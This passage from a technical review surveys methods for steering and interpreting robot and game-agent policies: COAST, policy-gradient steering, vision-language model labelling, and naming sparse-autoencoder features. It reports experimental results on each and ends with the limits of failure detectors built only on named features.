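On ten long simulated tasks, COAST raised the success rate of the robot policy π0.5 from 43% to 80%. A difference-in-means vector raised it to 47% and SAE-based steering to 60%. Miao and colleagues used an early checkpoint for this test because the fully trained policy rarely failed, so COAST may partly be making up for unfinished training. In a harder kitchen simulation, COAST also improved fully trained policies, such as GR00T N1.5, whose success rate rose from 59% to 75%. The main comparison lacks a control with random rescaling of equal strength,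 which would show how much the choice of directions matters.

π0.5 and GR00T are transformers. COAST also raised the success rate of Diffusion Policy from 32% to 46%, but that design exists in both convolutional and transformer versions, so the result is not clear evidence of transfer.

### Steering from reward

Contrasting activations by outcome can fail when an agent chooses between two equally good options. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) demonstrates this in a grid world with an upper and a lower route to the goal. The agent is a feed-forward network without memory. At the fork, it receives the same observation whichever route it then takes, so its activation h is the same and the difference is h − h = 0. Later activations differ, but they reflect where the agent has gone rather than what made it go there. A recurrent agent might avoid this problem, because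 its state at the fork could already differ depending on the route it plans to take.

Their method asks instead which change in the activation would have made the rewarded action more likely:

v = average of (G − b) ∇_h log π(action | observation)

G is the reward that followed the action, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and π is the probability the agent gave the action. Suppose the two entries of h are the scores for "up" and "down", and both actions have probability 0.5. The gradient is (0.5, −0.5) for "up" and (−0.5, 0.5) for "down". If there is one example of each action, with a reward of 1 for "up" and −1 for "down", and b = 0, then v is (0.5, −0.5). Adding v to h once raises the probability of "up" to 0.73.

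In the experiment, 43% of runs took the upper route without the vector and 82% did with it. The share was 41% with a difference-in-means vector, 49% with COAST, and 86% after fine-tuning the network.

Poupart and colleagues also steered Maia, a convolutional network with residual blocks that predicts human chess moves. They computed a separate vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic and a reward for the correct move. On new puzzles, each vector multiplied the typical probability of the correct move by about 1.5, slightly more than fine-tuning did. Using all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. Each vector also helped with the other two tactics, so the vectors probably capture something that tactical puzzles have in common, not just a single tactic. Poupart and colleagues caution that a vector's effect on behaviour does not establish what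 the vector means.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model can label recordings without a simulator. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes one that judges whether a robot completed its task, for about $0.19 of computing per 1,000 recordings. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on new recordings of a robot type it was trained on. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, its AUROC was 0.890, slightly below its base model's 0.900.

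Automatic labels can be wrong in a consistent direction. *OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5's judgements with human labels for 100 robot videos. GPT-5 wrongly accepted 10% of failures but missed about a third of successes. If it tends to miss successes in which the robot's hand hides the object, a probe trained on its labels could learn to detect whether the object is visible. Human labels aren't perfect either. In *RoboGaze* (2026), trained annotators judged whether generated robot videos contained a failure, and their agreement was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

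### Naming features afterwards

SAEs need no labels until after training. Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe 12 feature-task pairs, then tested whether the descriptions predicted the features' activity in new video clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. One plausible description, of an open gripper approaching a pot, scored only 0.42.

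In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) named features from a list of concepts set in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next", rather than writing free descriptions. They used simulator variables to determine when each concept was true. A feature received a concept's name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and if this also held on new episodes. They applied this method to three transformer policies: OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5. In an untrained copy of OpenVLA, no feature received a name.

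In simulation, a failure detector using only π0.5's named features had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one using the full activations. The names may also help explain a failure. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near bowl" is not, the robot may be closing its gripper too early. But an automatic report based on the named features identified the type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to gaps in the list of concepts. On a physical robot, the main detectors were not clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds.

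Accurately named features did not always steer the model as expected. In OpenVLA, holding a feature at a high value moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements. But in π0.5, activating a feature for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Probes trained with labels also pointed the wrong way, so the SAE was not the cause.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features to concepts in a game whose hidden rule the experimenters knew. A six-layer transformer had to sort shapes into four buckets under one of two rules, and could infer the rule only from which moves were accepted or rejected. For each concept, Tan and colleagues selected the features that were at least 80% precise. At least one of these features was active in 79% of the decisions that involved a given shape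 and in all of those that involved a given bucket. As a group, though, the bucket features were only 51% precise, because their false positives accumulated. The SAE was also trained to predict the agent's actions, so it is not surprising that some features corresponded to buckets.

One feature was active when the agent started an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, which was correct under only one of the two rules. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the agent testing a hypothesis. They could interpret it this way because they knew both rules.

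### Concepts that humans lack

An agent may rely on a concept that people have no word for and no rule for labelling. Researchers then have to train a probe on the nearest human concept, and its accuracy may only reflect a correlation between the two. Bush and colleagues suspected this of an agent they studied in a game other than Sokoban. The direction labels that had worked in Sokoban revealed little, while labels limited to the next 16 steps gave some evidence of a plan. The probe scores remained fairly low, perhaps because the agent plans in terms of other concepts.

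Researchers can use outcome and reward labels to find a direction that predicts failure or changes behaviour, even without a name for the concept. They can then test its effect with a causal intervention. The search-tree method used on AlphaZero can also find unfamiliar concepts, but it needs a way to tell which decisions are better, which chess provides.

None of these methods can establish that a human description of an unfamiliar concept is complete, because a description might fit every recorded example and still fail in a new situation. This limitation matters most for a safety monitor that uses only named features, as Ahmed and colleagues' detector does, because it ignores every feature that matches nothing on its list. A second detector on the full activations could still raise an alarm, but someone would have to work out the cause from the agent's behaviour.
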